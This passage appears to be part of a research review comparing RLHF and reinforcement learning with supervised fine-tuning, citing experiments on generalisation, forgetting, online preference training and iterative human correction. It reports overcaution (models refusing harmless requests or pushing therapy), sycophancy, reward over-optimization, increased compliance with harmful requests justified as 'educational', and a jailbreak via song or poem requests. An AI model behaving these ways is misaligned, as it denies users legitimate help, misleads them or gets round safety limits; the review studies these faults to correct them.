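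Over-optimization is also a problem in video. In VideoAlign, too much Flow-DPO training badly damaged the clips even as they improved on particular measures, and the reward model could still give high scores to clips that people considered markedly worse. VideoAlign limited the damage by training a small set of added parameters while keeping the original ones fixed. It also suggests mixing in supervised learning on high-quality clips. ReFL already did something similar with real images, and Zhang and colleagues did so with text answers, although one of their smaller models, InternVL-1B, did better without the SFT loss.

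## Controlled experiments on what causes the difference

The human trials compared whole training recipes, while later experiments hold parts of the recipe fixed. Most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use verifiable rewards instead of human judgements, so they are evidence about reinforcement learning against SFT but only indirect evidence about human feedback. The experiments that start from human comparisons are mostly older, and their final judges are usually other models.

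### Unfamiliar inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, asked which part of the RLHF process helps a model handle inputs unlike its training data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation project. They compared the SFT model, the same model after PPO, and the SFT model with best-of-16 sampling. Best-of-16 uses the reward model only to choose among 16 outputs, so including it separates the value of having a reward model from the effect of training against one.

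GPT-4 compared each system's summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-16 came first, RLHF second and SFT last, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which none of the systems had trained on. All three did worse on news by about the same amount, so RLHF's lead over SFT was about as large on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. The reward model remained fairly accurate on news. It predicted 75.8% of human choices between Reddit summaries and 71.6% between news summaries, on which people also agree with one another less.

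The results for general instructions were more favourable to RLHF. The team used models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions collected from other sources, the three systems again lost similar amounts. On instructions with several steps that build on one another, RLHF lost much less than SFT. Based on this single test set, Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as inputs get further from the training data, which would help to explain its success with chatbot users, whose requests vary widely.

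### Less varied answers

RLHF's summaries were better than SFT's but less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that RLHF's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than SFT's. A third measure of variety, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

They also measured variety across a collection containing one summary of each post. The RLHF model's collection was slightly less varied, so the model tended to produce a particular kind of text whatever the post was about. Best-of-16 showed no such loss on the measures of wording and meaning. Training against the reward model must therefore contribute to the loss, because selecting answers with a reward model is not enough to cause it.

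When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, quality fell, as expected, but so did variety within each set of 16. According to the formula for the best policy, a stronger penalty should pull the policy back towards the more varied SFT model. The result also seems to conflict with the image experiments, in which a penalty preserved variety. PPO may not have reached the policy that the formula describes.

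Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the variety of answers to general instructions. But their measures suit short texts, and the RLHF model gave longer answers than the others, which distorts the scores. They think SFT may be the better choice when variety matters, as in writing stories or generating many candidates to choose from.

### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, reported a much larger difference. They started from one SFT checkpoint of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and trained it further with either SFT or PPO, using the same amount of compute for each. A program checked the answers and supplied the reward.

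One task was a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For example, a jack, a 7, a 6 and an ace make 24 as 10 + 7 + 6 + 1 under the training rule and as (11 + 7 + 6) × 1 under the new one. A model that has memorised the training rule will still count the jack as 10.

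In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast", and the test required turns such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

| Test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new rule, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, new rule, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
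| Navigation, new directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, new directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game, new card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one. The SFT model's accuracy of 1.3% per step is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions after the prompt had asked for turns. That is a failure to follow instructions, but the model may still have been able to navigate. The scores for new cities also fit a test of only 18 routes, with 3 successes for the starting model, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. If so, SFT's decline was a single route.

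RL's gain on the card game was small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after a message from the checker. RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking, and by 5.99 points with ten rounds and the same amount of computation.

RL also needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker couldn't extract an answer to reward. Too much SFT was also harmful, because RL could not restore performance on the new rule when it started from a checkpoint that had overfitted to the training rule.

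### Forgetting old skills

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much damage SFT and RL cause when both reach the same performance on the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. RL used GRPO with a reward for success or failure and no KL penalty. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared each method's best trade-offs.

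Both RL and SFT improved performance on the new task, but RL left the old skills nearly unchanged while SFT weakened them. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in the old skills.

#### Distance from the starting model

To find out why, the team built a small experiment that they could repeat many times. They first trained a simple network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit of the right kind as correct, such as "8" for a picture of a 4. Many different policies could therefore score 100%, much as differently worded answers can all be right in language tasks.

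Suppose the starting model answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with 0.1 and "9" with 0.4 when shown that picture. RL rewards "4" and "8" equally. The fully correct policy closest to the starting model drops "9" and rescales the rest, answering "4" with probability 0.83 and "8" with 0.17. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.6) = 0.51. If an SFT dataset happens to label the picture "8", SFT pushes the model to answer "8" every time. That policy is also always correct, but its divergence from the starting model is much larger, at log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

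Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest of all the fully correct policies:

π† = the policy π that minimises KL(π ‖ π₀), among policies that are always correct

where π₀ is the starting model. RL does this without any explicit penalty, because it only reweights answers that the model already gives.

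In the digit experiment, the network's distance from the starting model on the new task predicted how much it forgot about clothing. When distance was measured by KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence averaged over the starting model's answers, a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. The version of KL in the theorem accounted for 93%, and the size of the change in the network's parameters accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL accounted for 71%.

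The team then constructed the SFT labels that would change the network the least while keeping it fully correct. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In this setting, RL's advantage came from the answers it trained on, and SFT could have the same advantage if given those answers.

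*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports the benefit of on-policy data but found a weaker link between distance and forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, KL divergence and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, which means a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Models that moved further did not always forget more, so distance is probably only part of the explanation.

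#### Fresh samples or negative feedback

Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of fresh samples and negative feedback on the chemistry task by testing all four combinations.

| | The model's own samples | Fixed answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Raises correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce: forgets little | SFT: forgets much more |
| Also lowers wrong answers | GRPO: forgets little | SimPO: forgets much more |

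1–0 Reinforce, which amounts to repeatedly sampling from the model and running SFT on the correct outputs, behaved like GRPO. SimPO, an offline preference method similar to DPO, behaved like SFT. Negative feedback made little difference to forgetting, which counts against the argument from learning theory that such feedback is RLHF's main strength. It might still matter in other ways, such as how quickly a model stops making a particular mistake.

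#### Human feedback can forget more

In InstructGPT, by contrast, RLHF lost more reading and translation ability than SFT, despite its fresh samples and KL penalty. One likely reason is that RLHF uses a learned reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO stops reinforcing answers to a question once they are all correct, because none scores above the group's average. A learned reward nearly always scores some answer slightly higher than the others, so the policy keeps changing. The proof that RL finds the nearest correct policy covers only right-or-wrong rewards, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not train against a reward learned from people. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that RLHF will preserve a model's abilities.

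### Online and offline training on the same preferences

Fresh samples do help when the reward comes from preference comparisons. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using four datasets that covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on the original comparisons relabelled the training data and evaluated the final results in place of people.

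Both arms used the same loss, which pushes the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities, relative to the SFT model, towards a fixed target. The offline arm trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm used them to train a smaller preference model, which then compared pairs of new answers from the policy. The policies had 770 million parameters. The researchers tried various settings for the offline arm but only one for the online arm, which should have favoured offline training.

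Policies trained online still generally performed better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and their best performance was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Swamy and colleagues later found a similar gap with other models.

#### Recording the online run

An online policy trains on a wider range of answers, which might explain its advantage. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair that an online run had produced, with its labels, and training a new policy on them. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because the same starting model receives the same updates. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets, with the chatbot conversations as the likely exception.

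The policy thus learned less from the same answers, prompts and labels when it saw them at the wrong point in training. A comparison between two answers is most useful while the policy is likely to produce those answers. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the timing need not be exact.

Better answers did not help much either. The team generated new pairs from the finished online policies, which performed very well, but an offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model. Generating the pairs from the SFT model itself, so that they resembled the policy's own early output, did help. Human raters' time is therefore more useful for comparing the current model's answers than for comparing excellent answers from another model.

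#### Good judges that write badly

The preference models predicted which answer would win more accurately than the offline policies did. Their training accuracy was 70% to 90%, depending on the task, while the policies peaked at about 70%. This difference probably doesn't explain why learning a separate preference model helps, because the offline policies that predicted preferences better did not write noticeably better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers, yet they predicted the original preferences no better than chance.

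Offline training learned to separate the two answers in each pair, which is what its loss rewards. A policy can do that without becoming more likely to write the preferred answer. The preferred answers in the dataset became less likely under every method, most clearly under offline training.

The gap between online and offline training also persisted with larger policies and with a loss closer to SFT's. However, a model did all the judging, and all the policies were small by current standards.

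### PPO, DPO and SFT

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two main algorithms, DPO and PPO, and included SFT baselines, so readers can examine how much of the gain over SFT depends on PPO.

In the conversation experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on a public set of 170,000 human comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the results. PPO's answers beat the SFT model's 58% of the time and lost 13% of the time, with the rest tied. DPO's won 53% and lost 16%. In direct comparisons, PPO beat DPO 42% to 30%. Offline DPO still achieved most of the improvement over SFT, so learning from preferences mattered more on this task than the choice of algorithm.

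The algorithm mattered much more on safety. The team used comparisons that favour a safe answer over an unsafe one, and the more helpful one when both are safe. Separate models scored the outputs.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on general instructions and safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
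| The same SFT, then four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| SFT on general instructions, then PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

DPO did badly when the answers in the comparisons were unlike the ones the model gave. Extra SFT on safe answers made the model's answers more like those in the comparisons and raised the safety rate by 16 points. Repeatedly generating new answers and labelling them with a reward model made DPO as safe as PPO, though not as helpful. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that feedback should be on the model's current output.

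#### A case where SFT won

Xu and colleagues also trained Code Llama on programming problems, using the results of running its programs on test cases as the reward. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Model size and difficulty | SFT | PPO | DPO on the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, introductory | 30.0% | 29.4% | 20.9% |
| 7B, competition | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
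| 13B, introductory | 33.7% | 36.4% | 33.0% |
| 13B, competition | 3.6% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| 34B, introductory | 38.6% | 44.4% | 34.2% |
| 34B, competition | 3.9% | 9.1% | 3.7% |

SFT slightly outperformed PPO on the smallest model, but with the largest model, PPO more than doubled SFT's score on competition problems. This is probably because RL can only reinforce successes that the model already has some chance of producing, and small models seldom solve hard problems. DPO did worse than SFT throughout, although the feedback was almost perfect. On a harder set of contest problems, the pass rates were 0% for ordinary DPO, 15.2% for SFT and 22.4% for PPO.

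Whether PPO outperformed SFT also depended on how the team implemented it. With the 34B model, a basic version of PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for SFT. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised PPO's result to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

### Giving SFT more and better data

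Three projects from 2026 suggest that SFT can do more than teach a model the format of its responses, and that some of its reported failures came from the data or the length of training. Chu and colleagues had cited an earlier project, LIMA, as showing that SFT works as a "format teacher", adapting the form of responses while drawing on abilities from pretraining. If SFT did only that, it would be unlikely to match RL on new tasks.

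#### Counting every attempt

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argued that earlier comparisons gave RL more to learn from. In their setup, RL generated eight attempts at each problem, while SFT saw one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning, including science and planning. RL raised the average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one solution per problem scored lower than RL, whether the solutions came from a stronger model, Qwen3 14B, or from the RL-trained model.

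Hou and colleagues then increased the SFT dataset in stages. SFT did almost as well as RL when trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number of correct attempts used in RL. It did about as well as RL when the dataset grew to about 138,000 solutions to match all of the RL attempts, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers. They suggest that imitating wrong answers helps because many of those attempts contain correct steps before the mistake.

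Larger datasets also included more of the uncommon ways to solve a problem. A language model identified 138 methods in the data, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more of the uncommon methods used them more often on other subjects and solved more questions with them. Hou and colleagues prove in a simplified mathematical model that RL learns all the correct methods evenly, while SFT learns only those that appear often enough in its examples.

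Fine-tuning on the best SFT dataset beat RL, but the RL-trained model produced 90% of that dataset, so SFT could not have replaced RL here. Some of the differences between models may also reflect the format of their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3 solution per problem scored 1.1%, well below chance. It is more likely that the grader could not find answers in the expected form than that the model knew almost nothing.

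#### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that researchers may have stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3 14B Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from a larger model, including false starts and checks. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics, but its progress in other subjects was mixed and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, most of those scores had risen above their starting level. During the dip, the model wrote very long responses and kept exploring unproductive paths. Its responses became shorter as its accuracy recovered.

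Repetition mattered more than the number of different examples. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 examples.

The content of the examples mattered too. All the datasets in the table had about 20,000 examples, and none taught coding or science.

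| Training data for Qwen3 14B | Competition maths (AIME) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written maths solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
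| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the human-written solutions, which were short and often skipped steps, made the model worse at almost everything. Researchers who used only such data would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. Training on reasoning about a simple arithmetic game improved the model's performance in mathematics, coding and science. The model seems to have learned habits such as checking its work and going back when an approach fails. Smaller models benefited less, and one with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing.

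Those habits also led the model to comply with more harmful requests, often after justifying them with phrases such as "for educational purposes". A rule-based detector found such justifications in 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests after training on long reasoning, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6.3% before training.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on other abilities were mixed. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. The SFT model was also trained on a stronger model's reasoning, while the GRPO model learned from its own attempts.

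#### Why these results conflict with the card game

Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT memorises, but the 2026 results show that this is not true in general. Ren and colleagues point out that Chu's team trained without long reasoning. A model trained only on final solutions has fewer general habits to learn.

The tests also measure different things. The card game and navigation tests change a rule so that what the model practised becomes wrong, whereas in the 2026 tests the practised habits remain useful in a new subject. A model could pass the second kind of test by checking its arithmetic carefully, yet fail the first because it still counts a jack as 10. Chu's finding may therefore hold for changed instructions even though SFT transfers well to other subjects.

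#### Moving the examples closer to the model

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, kept the ordinary SFT loss and changed the examples. Their aim was to keep the information in an expert's solution but express it in a way that the model being trained might have done. In mathematical terms, the target is

p*(x) = p(x) / Z if x is equivalent to the expert's solution, and 0 otherwise

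where p is the model's own distribution and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the distribution closest to the starting model among all those that give only acceptable answers, the same kind of target that RL approaches in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

The model cannot sample from this target directly if it would almost never solve the problem by itself. Karan and colleagues therefore build up a solution in blocks of 32 tokens and revise it as they go. At each revision, they cut the draft at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest with the expert's solution in its prompt. They accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours text to which the model gives a high probability without the expert's solution. On average, each revision moves the examples closer to the model's own distribution, or at least no further away.

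The table compares this with other training methods. "Old skills" is the average score on tests unrelated to the new task. In self-distillation, the model learns to match the predictions it makes when its prompt includes the expert's answer.

| Training | Chemistry | Old skills | Hard maths | Old skills | Medicine | Old skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 59.7% | 31.5% | 42.2% | 35.3% | 59.7% |
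| SFT on expert answers | 61.8% | 52.0% | 24.3% | 38.9% | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| SFT on answers the model rewrote once | 61.3% | 55.8% | – | – | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| Self-distillation | 61.8% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 40.4% | 46.6% | 50.1% |
| GRPO | – | – | 45.7% | 41.4% | – | – |
| SFT on resampled answers | 66.0% | 58.6% | 49.5% | 42.0% | 45.8% | 51.6% |

In mathematics, SFT on the original expert solutions made the model worse than it was before training. SFT on resampled solutions to the same problems beat GRPO, and running GRPO afterwards raised the score to 54.5%. The examples have to suit the particular model. Qwen did very badly when trained on examples resampled for Olmo, a model of similar size.

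SFT can also help when a model never solves a problem, because the model can still learn something from an expert's solution, whereas RL has no success to reinforce. Karan and colleagues found chemistry problems that an Olmo model never solved in many attempts before training but solved up to 67% of the time afterwards.

The resampling takes a lot of compute. By the researchers' formula, the model must generate about 270,000 tokens for a solution of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens. This happens only once, before training, but it removes much of the simplicity that makes SFT attractive.

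The medical questions most resemble the open-ended tasks for which developers use human feedback, because no simple program can check the answers, so a language model had to grade them. On these questions, the elaborate resampling did no better than asking the model to rewrite each answer once, and self-distillation scored slightly higher than both. Each of these methods lowered the model's scores on old skills by at least eight points.

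## Studies of people correcting models round by round

In the controlled experiments, researchers mostly used a fixed set of human data or had a program give the feedback. Developers often work in rounds instead, retraining the model each time on feedback about its latest faults. These projects are the most direct test of whether people can deliberately correct a model with RLHF.

### Feedback on the newest model

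For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. The workers saw two replies at each turn. In helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the better reply. In separate red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful reply. The team kept the two datasets apart, which let them adjust the balance between them. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting workers' choices about the other.

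The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons covered replies from a model without RLHF. Another 52,000 covered replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. Then, for about five weeks, the team retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and gave the new policies to the crowdworkers, who supplied 22,000 more comparisons. The team did this to keep the reward model accurate. A policy trained to score well soon writes better replies than most of those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable for such replies.

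People may have preferred the later models because they were trained on more data. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on the first 44,000 comparisons and another on about 15,000 from each of the three stages, keeping the settings and the total amount of data the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Judgements of better models' replies were evidently more useful than the same number of judgements of the original model's replies, which agrees with the online experiments of Tang and colleagues.

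The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 selection. The crowdworkers also probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data. The test also doesn't compare RLHF with SFT on demonstrations, because the starting model had only learned to behave without a prompt as it did when prompted with sample dialogues.

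Choices also became harder to predict with each stage. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of them in the first dataset, 70% in the second and 67% in the third, because two good replies are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) includes SFT versions, trained on 27,540 demonstrations written by annotators. When the team checked 180 demonstrations against the SFT model's answers, the model's were often just as good, so Meta shifted its effort to collecting human comparisons of model answers. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. The team used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version and added PPO after that.

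Meta tracked progress by comparing each version with ChatGPT. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness only after SFT and three versions of RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version won more than 60% of comparisons. People favored Llama 2 by a smaller margin. On about 4,000 prompts testing helpfulness, they preferred its largest model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. The repeated rounds clearly improved the model by automatic measures, but the comparison with SFT was uneven because RLHF received new data every week after SFT had stopped receiving any.

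*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of the same loop with an agent that built towers on request. The first round started from an agent trained by imitation and used 55,000 episodes. The project did not determine how much data each round needs or how best to alternate training with interaction.

### Looking for breaches of named rules

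A general preference for one reply doesn't show what was wrong with the other. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that can search the web (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). One rule was "Do not offer financial advice". Raters were assigned one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had. In a separate task, they chose the best of several replies.

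One reward model was trained to predict the raters' preferences, and another to estimate the chance that a conversation broke a given rule. The chatbot was then trained by reinforcement learning with both models, and raters judged the improved version. The final system also generated eight candidate replies and returned the one with the highest score. It broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so.

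Training Sparrow only on general preferences made it more popular but also more likely to break rules, so targeted feedback was needed to correct the rule-breaking.

Sparrow's SFT baseline is fairer than those in OpenAI's trials because it used the same human judgements as reinforcement learning. Glaese and colleagues fine-tuned it on replies that raters preferred and on good conversations that broke no rule. Both SFT and reinforcement learning reduced rule-breaking compared with a prompted model, and reinforcement learning combined with best-of-eight selection gave the best results overall. But when both methods used best-of-eight selection, raters judged answers with web evidence to be plausible and supported 78% of the time for reinforcement learning and 76% for SFT, a difference within the margin of error.

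Raters gave more consistent feedback when asked about specific rules than about harm in general. Glaese and colleagues asked raters to test whether the model would break a specific rule in 538 conversations, and whether it would be harmful in general in 540. When other raters reviewed the conversations, their agreement was 0.53 on whether any specific rule had been broken and 0.37 on whether the conversation was harmful, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

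Considering each rule separately also reduced the amount of data needed. The researchers measured how often a classifier scored a randomly chosen bad conversation as worse than a randomly chosen good one. A classifier that considered each rule separately did so 81% of the time after training on about 190 conversations, while a general safety classifier did so 77% of the time after training on twice as many.

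Specific rules can miss unanticipated faults. At least 19 of the conversations that probed for general harm revealed problems that no rule covered. Sparrow also did not get better at following several existing rules, including those against stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The team had collected less data on these rules out of concern for the raters' well-being. Some raters who compared replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly favoured replies that broke them.

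Meta's red-teaming gives a rough measure of correction over time. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Some early models called a request inappropriate and then answered it anyway, and asking for a song or poem often got round a refusal. Over several rounds, successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. New candidate models resisted an average of 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. Meta used the findings for both fine-tuning and reward modelling, so the improvement can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

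### Editing the reward itself

An ordinary reward model gives an answer a single score with no explanation. If it favours flattery, developers usually need new comparisons to change that. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward that people can read and edit:

r(x, y) = w₁ × s₁(x, y) + w₂ × s₂(x, y) + …

Each s is a language model's score for one behaviour, such as overstating certainty, and each w is a weight that developers can change. The researchers derived 329 behaviours from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and used 89 of them in their experiments. The initial weights came from AI feedback. Each model being trained ranked candidate answers using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers fitted the weights to those rankings.

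Suppose an honest review of a poem scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for sycophancy, while a flattering review scores 3 and 5. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and +0.3 on sycophancy, the flattering review wins 4.5 to 4.3. If a developer changes the sycophancy weight to −0.3, the honest review wins 3.7 to 1.5.

Gaebler and colleagues found such a fault in the reward fitted for Gemma 3 12B, which gave sycophancy a positive weight even though the constitution discourages it. Sycophancy also led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked models to rate the same text after the user claimed to like it or to dislike it. Penalising sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models tested. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the effect carried over to written arguments. Some of the difference remained,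 partly because the scoring was imprecise.

The experiment shows that developers can find and reverse an unwanted incentive before it affects training. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, since the preferences came from models and the training was SFT on the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set. Any errors in the scores would affect the model more under reinforcement learning. Developers also can't edit the weight of a behaviour that is missing from the list.

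### Taking over from a robot

A robot operator can step in halfway through an action, whereas a chatbot rater usually judges a finished reply. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used such interventions as training data in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises while an operator watches. If the robot gets stuck or seems likely to fail, the operator uses a 3D mouse to control it for a few steps, then lets it continue on its own.

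HIL-SERL keeps one store of demonstrations and another of the robot's experience. The operator's corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its data from each store, so the corrections have extra influence.

The reward comes from a classifier that checks camera images for success. Training the classifier takes about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which an operator can collect in around five minutes. HIL-SERL therefore combines human corrections with an automatic check, and doesn't use preference comparisons. It learns a value Q for each action a in each situation s by training towards

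Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where r is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If γ is 0.97, an action ten steps before success is worth about 0.74, and one 40 steps before it about 0.30. Faster routes to success therefore get higher values. If an operator's correction was clumsy, the robot can learn a better action, whereas imitation would copy the clumsy one.

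The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation trained on the same amount of human data.

| Task | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Hours of HIL-SERL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 95% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 79% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 1 |
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 8% | 100% | 1.25 |
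| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 6 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 49.7% | 100% | – |

HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Its advantage was small on easy tasks and very large on the hardest ones. Live correction doesn't explain all of that advantage, since the Jenga robot learned only from 30 demonstrations and its own practice because a person couldn't usefully take over in the middle of a whip stroke.

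Luo and colleagues found that robots improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. If an operator repeatedly takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the system overestimates how well the robot is doing, and training can become unstable. The later *ReF-HIL* (2026) measures how much human help robots need while training on five tasks, then tests the final policies without an operator.

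HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) applies similar feedback to a general robot model that takes in images and language and outputs movements. Its training method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, operators' corrections and the robot's own experience. A second model estimates how well the task is going, and RECAP uses these estimates to label each action by whether it turned out better than expected. The robot model learns to associate actions with these labels, and it is given the label for good actions when it performs a task. This allows failed attempts to serve as examples of what to avoid.

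*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP for humanoid robots in shops, argues that SFT on demonstrations gives a robot no way to improve from its own experience at work. This is true of fixed demonstrations, but SFT can also use live corrections. In HG-DAgger, an earlier method that Luo and colleagues describe, an operator takes over when the robot does badly, and the robot learns to imitate the corrections. A robot can therefore learn from human intervention without reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning can also use what happens when nobody intervenes.

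### Side effects of a correction

Because feedback also affects requests that no rater has seen, a correction can alter behaviour that nobody wanted to change.

At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many of the trained models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected harmlessness data. Red-teamers chose the more harmful reply, so the model learned what to avoid but had few thoughtful responses to harmful requests to learn from. Refusing was easy to learn and scored well. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and recommended asking raters to choose the best reply rather than the more harmful one.

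Llama 2 developed a milder form of the same fault. As Meta added safety data, the model more often refused harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Such refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. They were much more common on 210 prompts Meta had designed to look dangerous, so an average over typical requests would have hidden the problem.

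Other side effects had no obvious connection to the feedback. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta had trained it only on samples from the previous version, and reports that adding the best samples from all earlier versions solved the problem. Early RLHF versions also stopped following instructions such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. Meta corrected this with SFT on specially constructed conversations, after which the model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

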